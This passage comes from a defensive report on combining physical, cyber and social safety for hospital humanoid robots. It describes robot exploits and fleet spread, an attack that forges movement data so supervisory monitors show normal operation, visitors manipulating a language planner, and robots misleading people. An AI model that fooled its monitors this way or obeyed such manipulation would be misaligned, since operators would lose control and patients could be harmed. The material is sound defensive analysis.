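Unitree responded much faster than the manufacturer in the data that Haskard and colleagues cite. It added the ownership check in July, before the disclosure, and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward. The firmware fix took longer, and The Hacker News could not identify a fixed version on 28 August. According to Laflamme, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this version blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself.

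The cloud fix does not protect a robot with old firmware from an attacker who already has the key or who gets into the owner's account. It also does not block the first route, which does not use the cloud.

The motion computer controls the motors, camera and loudspeaker, so an intruder with root access to it should be able to cause a collision. Paganini quotes Laflamme as warning that an intruder could disable collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme inferred this from the access he had, and the published accounts of UniBLEed do not describe a test. The attack on the Yicai reporter makes the inference plausible, but DARKNAVY may have used different flaws.

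### From one robot to a fleet

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so they share its flaws. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the Bluetooth flaw from the 2025 audit affected four Unitree models. The flaw's discoverers warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and compromise them without human help. Laflamme demonstrated this kind of spread in 2026, but only between two robots in one room, and the cloud fix has since blocked that exact method. How far such an infection would travel through a hospital is unknown, though it would spread more easily at first among robots that share a charging room.

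An attack can spread much further through a cloud service than over Bluetooth. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own genuine digital certificate, but the permissions were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million device serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent replies linked to the command feature. These figures suggest how many machines the flaw might have exposed, but there is no public evidence that criminals used it. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything.

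Each robot therefore needs its own key, and the cloud service must also limit what each key can do. The hospital should install updates on one or two robots first, so that a malicious or faulty update cannot disable the whole fleet overnight.

A database gives some idea of how common such weaknesses are. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from the security company VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 897 of the database's 1,134 assessed records describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 describe ones that required touching the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 involved attacks that needed neither a login nor any action by the user, and 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix.

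The group judged that 81 of the 255 flaws could seriously affect physical safety, which is not a count of attacks. The database contains only flaws that someone has looked for and published, and researchers can test Bluetooth more easily than motors, so these shares may not hold for robots in general.

### When the screen looks normal

An operator can stop a hijacked robot only if they notice that something is wrong. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) showed how an intruder can keep factory staff from noticing. They analysed more than three million data packets from seven industrial robots by six manufacturers, and built an automated attack from the weaknesses they found. The attack changed how the robots moved and sent false movement data to the supervisory system, the software factory staff use to watch their machines, so the system showed normal operation while the robots did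 their work badly.

Pu and colleagues tested the attack on all seven robots. It defeats many anomaly detectors because they rely on the movement data being authentic. Even a detector with a perfect model of the robot can miss the attack, since the intruder has made the data fit the model.

Factory robots are especially easy to imitate because they repeat the same movements. An intruder can record an ordinary cycle and replay it later. The hospital robot meets different people and obstacles on every trip, so an old recording would soon stop matching the ceiling camera footage. But its status messages are so simple that an intruder could easily forge one that reads "sample delivered".

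The remedy is a measurement that does not pass through the compromised computer. In a factory, this could be the robot's power draw from the mains, which changes as the robot moves. In the hospital, the scan at the laboratory door and the ceiling cameras would also work.

### What each protection stops

Engineers have several standard protections against intruders, and each covers a different part of the route to the motors.

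| Protection | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | At start-up, each program checks the signature of the next before running it | Altered software that would survive a restart | Flaws in genuine software |
| Attestation | A protected chip signs a record of the software that started, and another computer checks it | A robot with altered software rejoining the fleet unnoticed | Changes made after the record |
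| Signed updates | The robot installs only software with the manufacturer's signature | Forged or altered updates | A stolen signing key, or a faulty genuine update |
| ROS 2 access control | Each program has a certificate and a list of the messages it may read or send | A chatbot service sending motor commands | A compromised program with permission to send them |
| Information-flow rules | Data keeps a label of its source, and untrusted data cannot affect critical commands without a check | A visitor's file or words reaching the motors unchecked | Wrong labels |
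| Network zones | Firewalls allow only listed connections between groups of machines | A hacked office computer reaching the robot | An attacker in the same zone, or beside the robot with Bluetooth |

Secure boot and signed updates would probably not have prevented UniBLEed, because the flaws were in Unitree's own software, but they could have stopped an intruder from making the change permanent. ROS 2 access control would have been more likely to block the first route, which INCIBE traces partly to control messages that the robot accepted without authentication.

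Encrypted updates still need a digital signature. Encryption hides a file's contents, but anyone with the key can make a new file that decrypts correctly. With signatures, the manufacturer keeps the private key that creates them, and the robot has only the public key that checks them, so taking a robot apart does not help an attacker forge an update.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an attacker could recover the key material that protected Unitree's updates, alter an update and have a robot accept it as genuine. As of February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all the company's current products, but there was no publicly documented way to deliver an altered update to a robot.

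Network zones are often the quickest protection to add, and the industrial security standard IEC 62443 is organised around them. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms that let anyone who could reach one network port run commands without logging in. Company firewalls usually block that port from the internet, but a hacked workstation on the same factory network could reach it. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, and putting the arms in a separate zone would protect those whose owners have not yet installed the update.

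If the access rules, the labels and the safety filter all run on the motion computer, an intruder with root access can switch off all three. At least one limit on movement should therefore run on separate hardware that the motion computer cannot reprogram.

### Fitting security into a 1 ms control cycle

Checking and encrypting messages takes time, and a balance controller that runs at 1 kHz has only 1 ms for each cycle. A rough calculation, using assumed rather than measured times, shows which security methods fit within that limit.

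The G1's main processor has cores that run at 2.4 GHz, so one of them completes 2.4 million clock cycles in 1 ms. Suppose that a message has 500 bytes, and that encrypting and authenticating it with a shared key costs 50 clock cycles per byte, which is slow for such a processor. The cost is then

500 × 50 = 25,000 clock cycles ≈ 0.01 ms.

The receiver needs about the same time to check and decrypt the message, so both ends together use about 2% of the control cycle. If creating and checking a public-key signature take 500,000 clock cycles each, the two steps take about 0.42 ms, or 42% of the control cycle. Secure DDS therefore uses public keys when two programs first connect, and faster shared-key cryptography for the messages that follow.

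A motor's microcontroller is much slower. If it runs at 64 MHz and needs 300 clock cycles per byte, checking a 40-byte command takes 0.19 ms, or 19% of the control cycle. The check may still fit, but it leaves less time to control the motor.

An occasional late message would do little harm, because in the pendulum model of the hospital robot, an uncorrected offset grows by only 0.3% in 1 ms. A long interruption is more dangerous. For example, two programs might need half a second to reauthenticate after a connection drops. The robot should set up its secure connections before it stands up, and exchange new keys while the old ones still work.

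Average delays can hide this problem. The controller runs 3.6 million cycles an hour, so a delay that affects one message in a million will occur several times an hour. The hospital should ask the manufacturer for the longest delays measured on the robot with all its programs running, not just the average.

### Why a signed message can still be dangerous

A valid signature shows that a command came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but the command may still be unsafe or one that the key holder should not have sent.

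A correctly signed command can be dangerous in several ways. An intruder with root on the edge server may be able to sign commands with the server's key, and the robot will accept them as genuine. A cloud planner misled by a false sign can send a bad plan over a secure connection. The sender may also have too much authority, as the Shark vacuums did, or send a wrong number, which a signature does not correct. The security company Trend Micro found that the motion server of an industrial robot did not properly check the coordinates it received over the network, and that invalid values made the robot move in unintended ways.

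A signed command can also become dangerous before the robot carries it out. The edge server may sign "Walk forward 2 m" when the corridor is clear, but three seconds later a patient may have stepped into it. A counter or an expiry time in the signed message lets the robot reject old commands, including ones that an intruder recorded and resent. Even a fresh command may be unsafe if it is based on a camera image from before the patient appeared.

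Signing a whole mission limits what an intruder can request, but the robot still has to check each command against its surroundings. If the nurse's request, the server's key and the message are all genuine, only a check on the movement itself will keep the robot from walking into the patient.

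## Safety in dealings with people

A robot can harm someone even if every movement is within its limits. It might point people towards a blocked exit or frighten a frail man into stepping backwards. Social interaction safety covers such cases, and three questions define it: whether people can manipulate the robot, whether the robot or whoever controls it can manipulate people, and whether ordinary dealings with it can do harm without an attacker.

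Surve and colleagues found the social interface to be the least developed part of humanoid security. Researchers have documented attacks on it but have tested few practical defences.

### Can people manipulate the robot?

Anyone in a hospital corridor can talk to a robot there, so an attacker doesn't need access to its network. A visitor might claim to be a doctor and ask for a patient's morphine. As with other kinds of prompt injection, the language planner cannot verify the claim from the words alone.

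Genuine staff can also cause trouble by giving conflicting orders, because a robot that always obeys the latest order lets whoever spoke last override the others.

People often pressure a robot by repeating a request. If the planner approves 5% of improper requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The robot should therefore record its first refusal and pass repeats of the request to a nurse instead of deciding again each time.

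Some orders are harmful only because the right person has not agreed to them. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks for a robot. Each chatbot accepted between 1 and 10. The only task all four accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user, with no mention of permission. Moving a wheelchair aside is helpful if its owner asked, but otherwise it can leave the owner stranded.

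The chatbots misjudged about a fifth of all the tasks, which included harmless ones, when the prompt asked only how difficult each task was. The share fell to about an eighth when the prompt also asked whether the task was acceptable. The researchers ran each prompt once, on models that are now almost three years old, and did not test a physical robot. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current products, but they suggest that a robot should explicitly check whether a task is acceptable.

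Surve and colleagues recommend tying the robot's rules for dealing with people to authenticated sessions. In the hospital, a nurse could tap a badge on the robot, which would then attach the nurse's role to any request in the next minute. Someone could steal the badge, so the riskiest orders, such as those for controlled drugs, need a second confirmation.

### Can the robot manipulate people?

People may follow a robot even when they have good reason not to. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room, and half of the participants saw it navigate badly on the way. While each participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and the fire alarm went off. The robot then directed the participant away from the exit they knew and contradicted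 a standard exit sign.

All 26 participants followed the robot. Several mentioned its illuminated sign, which identified it as an emergency guide. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed it even after a researcher had told them it was broken, and some headed for a dark room with furniture blocking the way. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could make people doubt the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

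The result shows that people strongly tend to obey the robot, but not necessarily that they trust it. The researchers also considered that participants might have sensed no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow. Even if only 90% of people would follow such a robot, all 26 participants would do so about 6% of the time. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

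Later work has varied this design. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that the main difficulty is making an emergency convincing to participants who always know they are in an experiment, because an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes trials with nearly 70 people, who could follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come. Instead of following the robot, most people in a separate simulation followed a crowd running towards a different exit. The robot's influence therefore seems to depend heavily on who else is there.

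*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) concludes that robots should keep out of people's way in an evacuation, because of the risk of overtrust and the legal and ethical problems, though it accepts that active guidance can help disoriented people. Under this rule, the hospital robot would move aside when the alarm sounds and say nothing about exits. An intruder with root access could still make it give directions, so the hospital should also tell everyone that its robots never guide evacuations.

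A robot can also persuade people to let it through a locked door. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot at the entrances of two Harvard student dormitories, where a hidden operator drove it and chose its phrases. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company. The table shows how often people helped in the 72 trials, which involved 108 people.

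| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise had the clearest effect, raising the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, yet people helped it in 13 of them. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. In some of these trials, people may also have thought of a bomb only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about their concerns. In an article by Harvard's engineering school, Booth expressed concern that only one person had considered whether the robot had permission to enter.

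Booth and colleagues also claim that individuals were as likely to help the robot enter as leave. This claim is too strong because the samples were too small to show that the true rates are equal. The observed rates were 19% and 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study also did not compare the robot with a human stranger, so ordinary politeness may explain much of the result. In an American airport test that the study cites, undercover agents followed staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

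An attacker could get a robot into a hospital pharmacy without hacking the hospital's own, by using a similar machine with a copied logo and a tray of sample tubes. Whether staff would let it in out of trust or politeness, the door should check a robot's credentials electronically, and staff should know not to hold the door open for one.

Booth and colleagues cite a home experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people were less willing to follow a robot's unusual instructions when they could not undo the effects. A manipulative robot might therefore do best with small, reversible requests whose consequences are not obvious, such as asking someone to hold a door or lend a badge.

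### Can ordinary dealings do harm?

A robot can cause an injury without touching anyone, by frightening them. In the dormitory study, one student froze when the robot spoke, then shouted for the security guard and ran towards him. Another slowly backed off and used a door about 20 m away. A patient recovering from surgery could fall while running or backing away from a robot, and a limit on contact force would not prevent the fall.

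Keeping a comfortable distance would help, but comfort varies from person to person. Azeem and colleagues cite a robot that used people's assumed cultural preferences to decide how far away to stay, and they tested language models on the same task. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B an unfinished sentence about meeting a person of a certain kind and calculated the probability each model assigned to "close", "moderate" and "far" as the next word. A robot built this way would choose the most probable option.

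GPT-3.5 predicted that only an autistic person would prefer the robot to stay far away, but Mistral 7B predicted this for atheists and Jewish people. Since the predictions differed, they are more likely to reflect associations in the models' training data than people's real preferences. Azeem and colleagues count "far" as harmful because keeping away from someone can be a slight. But some autistic patients may well want more space, so the robot should ask them.

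The models treated people unequally in other tasks too. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people low trust as partners in manufacturing work, and Mistral 7B chose a fearful facial expression for an Arab person. In a rescue task, the bias was often reversed, with both models giving low priority to white and able-bodied people.

These results come from text-only prompts in which the researchers deliberately included the personal characteristic, so they show what could happen if designers let such details reach the planner. The hospital could instead store "keep 2 m away" in a patient's robot settings and leave out the diagnosis. However, a model that receives camera images can still detect a wheelchair or the colour of someone's skin.

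A robot may also misread distress. Azeem and colleagues point out that scientists dispute whether facial expressions reveal a fixed set of emotions, yet three of the four chatbots rated sorting people by emotion as feasible. If the hospital robot estimates distress at all, it should use the estimate only to become more cautious. It could slow down or call a nurse when a patient frowns, but it should never treat a smile as permission to come closer.

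The robot can also reveal private information while doing its job properly. Announcing a patient's name and medicine in a shared room tells everyone there about the illness. Li and colleagues list leaks from an agent's memory as a threat, and a robot can cause one without an attacker by repeating one patient's story to the next. Its cameras also need limits. Two of the four chatbots accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, although all four refused when the prompt named the offence.

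### Turning a social rule into a check

A program cannot check a rule such as "be considerate". The program needs something the robot can measure or look up, a limit, and an instruction for what to do when the robot is unsure. The table gives examples for the hospital robot, with invented numbers.

| Social rule | Check | If the robot is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Do not crowd people | The robot stops approaching at 1.2 m | Treat the object as a person |
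| Be gentle near frail patients | Speed stays below 0.3 m/s within 3 m of them | Use this limit for everyone |
| Obey the right people | A list shows which role may give which order | Refuse and call a nurse |
| Ask before moving someone's belongings | The owner's agreement is on record | Leave them in place |

The approach distance can become a limit on speed. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres, the robot's speed towards that person in metres per second must satisfy

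*v* ≤ max(0, (*d* − 1.2)/2).

The robot may approach at 0.9 m/s from 3 m away and at 0.4 m/s from 2 m away, but it must stop approaching at 1.2 m. At shorter distances, (*d* − 1.2)/2 is negative, so without the zero in the formula, a child who ran up to the robot would force it to step backwards, perhaps into someone behind it.

This check limits the robot's own approach, but it cannot guarantee a gap of 1.2 m because people can walk up to the robot. It also depends on the sensors. If they overestimate the distance by 30 cm, the robot will stop only 90 cm away. The hospital would also have to find out from its patients whether 1.2 m is comfortable, because the check doesn't test that.

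If a robot has to ask a nurse to approve every step, the nurse will probably start approving without reading the requests. The robot should save its questions for actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else's body, belongings or privacy.

### A nurse, a patient and a visitor disagree

Suppose that the hospital gives the robot the following rule for delivering medicine to a bedside:

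- Anyone may tell the robot to stop or back away.
- Only the patient may let it come closer than 1.2 m.
- Only a nurse on duty may change what it delivers, or to whom.
- It discusses the medicine only with the patient and the nurse.
- If two valid orders conflict, it follows the one that keeps it further away, and calls a nurse.

The rule works well when the patient invites the robot closer and a visitor says, "I'm her daughter, give it to me." The visitor has no authority over the delivery, so the robot gives the patient her medicine.

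A unified safety stack works less well when a patient tells a robot to leave, a nurse radios it to stay until the patient has taken a tablet, and a visitor insists that the patient is confused. The robot backs away and calls a nurse to the bedside. This respects the patient's refusal, but a delay could harm her if she is delirious and the dose is urgent. The robot cannot tell a considered refusal from confusion, so a clinician has to judge. The hospital can limit the delay by having the robot alert a second person if nobody comes within two minutes.

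The rule fails badly if the patient gets up, loses her balance and grabs the robot's arm. The nurse and the patient both tell the robot to stay still, but the visitor misreads the scene and shouts, "Get away from her." This order is valid under the rule and keeps the robot further away, so the robot steps back and the patient falls.

The robot could avoid this by staying still whenever its joints register someone leaning on it. A visitor could then deliberately hold it in place, but that is usually less serious than a fall. This fix needs information from the balance controller, so engineers cannot write the social rule separately from the robot's physical safeguards.

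The hospital needs to decide how to handle some gaps. A visitor could block every delivery by repeatedly telling the robot to back away. Another visitor might be the patient's legal representative and have a right to information that the list does not recognise.

### Do dignity, fairness and culture belong in the same stack?

The main argument for keeping physical safety separate from fair and respectful treatment is that they need different kinds of checks. A robot can measure its distance to a person many times a second, but it takes many encounters to establish whether it treats one group worse than another. People also disagree about what counts as fair or respectful, and including these questions in a safety system could delay agreement on hazards that nobody disputes. Azeem and colleagues cite a paper by Khlaaf that distinguishes safety from value alignment because a system can meet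 its intended goals and still be unsafe.

Feng and colleagues take the opposite view and include alignment with human intent in their definition of safety. This broader definition is useful, but it does not settle whose intent should prevail at the bedside, where the nurse, the patient and the visitor want different things.

The strongest argument for including fairness comes from collision avoidance. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. If a detector finds 99.5% of adults but only 95% of children, and one person in 20 in the corridor is a child, its overall detection rate is 99.3%, yet it is ten times as likely to miss a child as an adult. Reporting the rate for each group is therefore an ordinary part of testing a safety function.

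Leaving fairness to someone else has also worked poorly. Azeem and colleagues cite interviews in which developers at each stage of the AI supply chain considered fairness important but thought another stage should handle it. Azeem and colleagues' own remedy is a strict standard under which a system is unsafe if it fails a single test prompt. That standard suits an aircraft part, but perhaps no general language model could meet it, and it doesn't distinguish a chatbot with one failure from one with ten.

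A reasonable compromise is to put all these harms in one threat model and one set of release tests, but to run the checks in different places. Detection rates for each group belong in the tests of the collision system. Permission and privacy rules can block an action before it starts. People who can change the rules need to review the robot's records regularly for unequal waiting times or refusals.

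Culture fits least well into fixed rules. Azeem and colleagues note that robotics researchers usually equate it with nationality. A rule based on nationality would set the same approach distance for every patient from the same country. The hospital can instead start with one distance for everyone and let each patient change it.

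## Combining evidence from all the domains

The bedside rule let a patient fall because the program that chose between the orders had no data from the robot's joints. A unified stack would close such gaps by passing evidence between domains. Its designers would also have to find out which safeguards rely on the same thing, because those can fail together.

### Why good safeguards fail together

Suppose the hospital robot has three checks against attacks, and each misses 10% of them. If the checks fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001).

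Now suppose that 5% of attacks corrupt the LiDAR data, that all three checks rely on it, and that all three then fail. If each check still misses 10% of attacks overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the others. The share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%,

which is 50 times as high. Tests of each check on its own would not reveal the difference. A fourth check on the same LiDAR data would hardly help either, but moving one of the three to an independent sensor would reduce the share to about 0.5%.

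Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several safeguards fail together. The source could be a shared clock, battery or motion computer, or the training data behind both the language planner and the plan gate.

A robot can also become unsafe even when every part meets its specification. If the camera software, the network and the planner are each allowed a delay of 100 ms, the robot may act on a picture that is 300 ms old. A robot walking at 0.9 m/s moves 27 cm in that time. Feng and colleagues see the main risk in broken "contracts" between modules, which are one module's assumptions about the accuracy, timing or meaning of another's output.

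### Spera's argument that safety does not compose

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, argues that approving components one at a time cannot guarantee a safe system. A capability is something a system can do, and some capabilities become available only when several others are present together. Spera writes this as a rule such as {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything a system can eventually do if it starts with that set. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

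In the hospital, let *u*₁ be opening the medicine cupboard, *u*₂ taking delivery orders from visitors, and *f* handing a controlled drug to a visitor. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

A robot is safe with either of these abilities alone but unsafe with both. This example is the whole proof, and it is correct. Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades.

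Better component design can sometimes fix the problem, though Spera also claims that it cannot. For example, if the cupboard opens only for a nurse's badge, the dangerous combination disappears. The theorem shows that engineers cannot find such a fix by examining each component without considering what it will be connected to.

The model only partly fits robots. It treats each capability as present or absent, so it cannot represent how three acceptable delays can add up to a dangerous one. It also implies that removing a capability from a safe system always leaves it safe. That is reasonable for the ability to open cupboards, but a walking robot without balance control falls over. The model therefore works better for abilities that can do harm than for safeguards.

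The three-capability example contradicts another of Spera's theorems, which states that capabilities have diminishing returns, each enlarging the closure less when the system already has more capabilities. In the example, adding *u*₂ enlarges the closure by one if the system is empty but by two if it already has *u*₁. Spera's performance guarantee for a simple method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, but the main result does not.

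Spera's data come from 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used software tools. In 42.6% of them, some step needed at least two things at once. Spera notes that this does not show that any safety incident occurred, and none of the tasks involved a robot.

The most useful result for a hospital is a procedure in which engineers list the smallest forbidden combinations once, then check every new skill or robot against the list. For a large system, the full list can take a very long time to draw up, and it will contain only dangers that follow from the written rules.

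### Four monitors and a shared record

Existing proposals supply the main parts of a design that would combine evidence from all three domains. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring layer that assesses risk in perception, planning and control, and an intervention layer with two gates. The decision gate is a form of plan gate, and the action gate is a safety filter on motor commands. It must be impossible to bypass either gate.

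The table fits the four monitors that Li and colleagues name into this scheme, with the hospital robot as the example.

| Monitor | What it compares | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The plan and the authorised request | The plan includes a stop at the pharmacy that nobody ordered |
| Surroundings | Different sensors and the map | The LiDAR detects an obstacle that the cameras do not |
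| Control | Commanded and measured motion | A residual test shows the body leaning further than it should |
| Communications | Actual and expected messages | An unknown device sends a motor command |

The monitors would write to a shared record of how far the robot can trust each input. Each entry would give the input's source and time, the sensors and programs it depends on, who could have altered it, and how likely it is to be false. The list of dependencies would let the robot recognise when two warnings come from the same fault.

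If the record marks the LiDAR as doubtful, the planner can choose a wider corridor, the plan gate can reject plans that bring the robot close to patients, and the controller can reduce the walking speed. The controller must never wait for the record, so it should read the latest local copy in each 1 ms cycle and switch to cautious limits if that copy is too old.

A single risk score would lose much of this information. Kim and colleagues instead want monitors to pass on evidence in a form the gates can use directly. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child comes towards its path. Their monitor defines a zone around the child that the robot must stay out of, and increases the zone's radius from 0.3 m to 1.0 m because the pan is hot. The robot slows down and takes another route, provided the action gate can keep this distance. A fixed rule against hot objects near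 children might freeze the robot with the pan in its hand.

A shared record can also prevent several modules from each adding a margin for the same error. Suppose the LiDAR may be wrong by 20 cm. If the planner, the plan gate and the controller each add 20 cm on both sides, a robot 60 cm wide needs a gap of 1.8 m, although 1 m would be enough. Kim and colleagues recommend leaving the margin to the module that can enforce it most precisely, usually the action gate.

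### What untrusted information may change

The record needs provenance labels as well as a probability of error, because a visitor's request can be sincere and harmless even if the visitor has no right to make it. Information-flow control keeps these labels attached as programs copy and combine data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data separately for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). A sign in the corridor is untrusted and public. A patient's remark about her illness is untrusted and secret, so it should neither change the robot's task on its own nor reach other visitors.

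When a program combines several inputs, the result gets the lowest integrity among them:

*I*(result) = min(*I*(input 1), *I*(input 2), …, *I*(condition)).

The condition is whatever determined that the step should happen. If a visitor's remark determines whether the robot turns left, the turn has low integrity even though the command for it came from the robot's own library. *SPA* (2026), which applies such labels to software agents, also stresses that processing cannot raise integrity. A language model's summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted, so an attacker can't use the model to make the email's content trusted.

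Low-integrity data must not change a high-integrity decision without a check. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the memory of language-model agents, traces this kind of protection to a model Biba published in 1977.

Applying the rule strictly would stop the hospital robot from doing anything. Anyone can put an object in front of its camera, so a stranger can partly control any image and every step that depends on it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar problem in software agents, where labels quickly become too restrictive as a model reads more text. One remedy is to keep untrusted text in a variable that the planning model never reads. A separate model, which cannot act, reads it instead.

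The hospital robot's planner could work from the nurse's request alone, while a second model reads signs and reports only whether the floor is wet. That model's output is still untrusted, but letting it slow the robot down does little harm.

The other remedy is endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The table lists possible rules for the hospital.

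| Input | What it may do unchecked | What needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in the corridor | Slow the robot down | Changing the destination, which a nurse must confirm |
| Visitor's voice | Make the robot pause or back away, if nobody is leaning on it | Changing a delivery, which a nurse must confirm |
| LiDAR | Add an obstacle to the map | Declaring a route clear, which the cameras must confirm |
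| Plan from the cloud | Propose steps | Carrying them out, which the plan gate must approve |

These rules let untrusted inputs make the robot more cautious but not less. When the robot slows down in response, it has to keep its balance.

A message with a valid signature can still be wrong. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes this point about sensor data in ROS 2, whose security features cannot verify that the data match the robot's physical state.

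Endorsements also need to expire. In *PerMIT*, a user's confirmation covers one value and one tool, and remains valid as long as the system keeps its copy of that value. This would suit an email address, but not a confirmation that a corridor is clear, because a patient may enter the corridor a minute later.

Labels cannot show whether untrusted information is true. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires "judgment integrity", under which only the task-relevant content of untrusted data may affect a decision. A false wet-floor sign still looks task-relevant. The label limits how the sign can affect the robot's actions, but the robot needs other evidence, such as a slipping foot, to judge whether the floor is wet.

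Vision-language-action models mix the instruction and the image inside one network, so every movement takes the label of the least trusted input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each input contributed to an output. This would be less restrictive, but it would protect less well than a fixed rule, because an input that contributes little can still change the output in an important way.

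In *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2*, Pandya, Kumar and colleagues built Picaros, which adds information-flow control to the robot middleware ROS 2, because ROS 2 gives programs little control over what other programs do with their data. Picaros uses secrecy labels, according to Surve and colleagues. These could help keep a camera feed from leaking, but the rule about untrusted signs needs integrity labels. No published robot appears to carry such labels from its sensors through a language planner to its motors.

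### How much several alarms prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine alarms from different domains. The strength of an alarm is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the alarm is during an attack as without one. If the alarms are independent,

odds after the alarms = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃.

Suppose the odds of an attack during one trip to the laboratory are 1 to 10,000, and three alarms go off. The LiDAR disagrees with the cameras (likelihood ratio 20), the LiDAR disagrees with the map (15), and an unknown device sends a message on the robot's network (10). All these numbers are invented. Multiplying the initial odds by the three ratios gives odds of 3,000 to 10,000, or a probability of about 23%.

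However, a dirty LiDAR lens would trigger both LiDAR alarms. If the map alarm always follows the camera alarm, whatever the cause, it adds no information. The two then count as one alarm with a ratio of 20, so the odds of an attack are 200 to 10,000, a probability of only about 2%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. The correct ratio for the map alarm is

P(map alarm | camera alarm, attack) / P(map alarm | camera alarm, no attack).

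If these probabilities are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5 instead of 15, and the probability of an attack is about 2.9%.

The difference affects what the robot should do. Suppose that a successful attack would do as much damage as 1,000 minutes of delay, that slowing down delays the robot by 1 minute, and that taking it out of service for an inspection takes 30. If either measure would prevent the damage, slowing down is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.1%, and an inspection when it is above 3%. At 23% the hospital should inspect the robot, but at 2% the robot should only slow down. A system that counted the dirty lens twice would send healthy robots for inspection, and staff would learn to ignore its warnings.

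The probability that the LiDAR is wrong is separate from the probability of an attack. If the lens is dirty, the LiDAR may be 95% likely to be wrong even though an attack is very unlikely, and the robot should then rely on its other sensors. The record needs both probabilities, the first for choosing the immediate response and the second for deciding whether to look for an intruder.

A monitor's silence is also evidence against an attack. If the communications monitor raises an alarm in 80% of attacks and on 8% of ordinary trips, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.92, or about 0.22. Together with a single LiDAR alarm, this would put the probability of an attack at about 0.04%. But an intruder may have switched the monitor off, so its silence should count only if the robot can confirm that the monitor is still working.

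The prior is the least certain number in the calculation. If someone publishes a flaw in the robot's software and the prior odds rise to 1 to 1,000, three independent alarms raise the probability of an attack to 75% instead of 23%. The likelihood ratios are uncertain as well, because hospitals have few real attacks to learn from and attackers change their methods to avoid alarms. The calculation is therefore better for finding double-counted evidence than for producing a precise probability.

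### What published designs leave out

The proposals for a whole stack differ in which domains they join and in how far they explain the connection.

| Proposal | What it joins | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Warnings from all three domains | How the monitors work and how to combine them |
| Kim and colleagues | Limits on motion, checks on plans, and people's expectations | Monitoring of networks and firmware |
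| Feng and colleagues | Checks on tasks, data, timing and motion, with a response and an audit | How to weigh conflicting evidence |

Kim and colleagues show by argument that safety training, motion limits and plan checks each miss hazards that another can catch. This falls short of their claim that modular guardrails are necessary. They report no experiment, and their argument does not show that their two gates would catch enough hazards.

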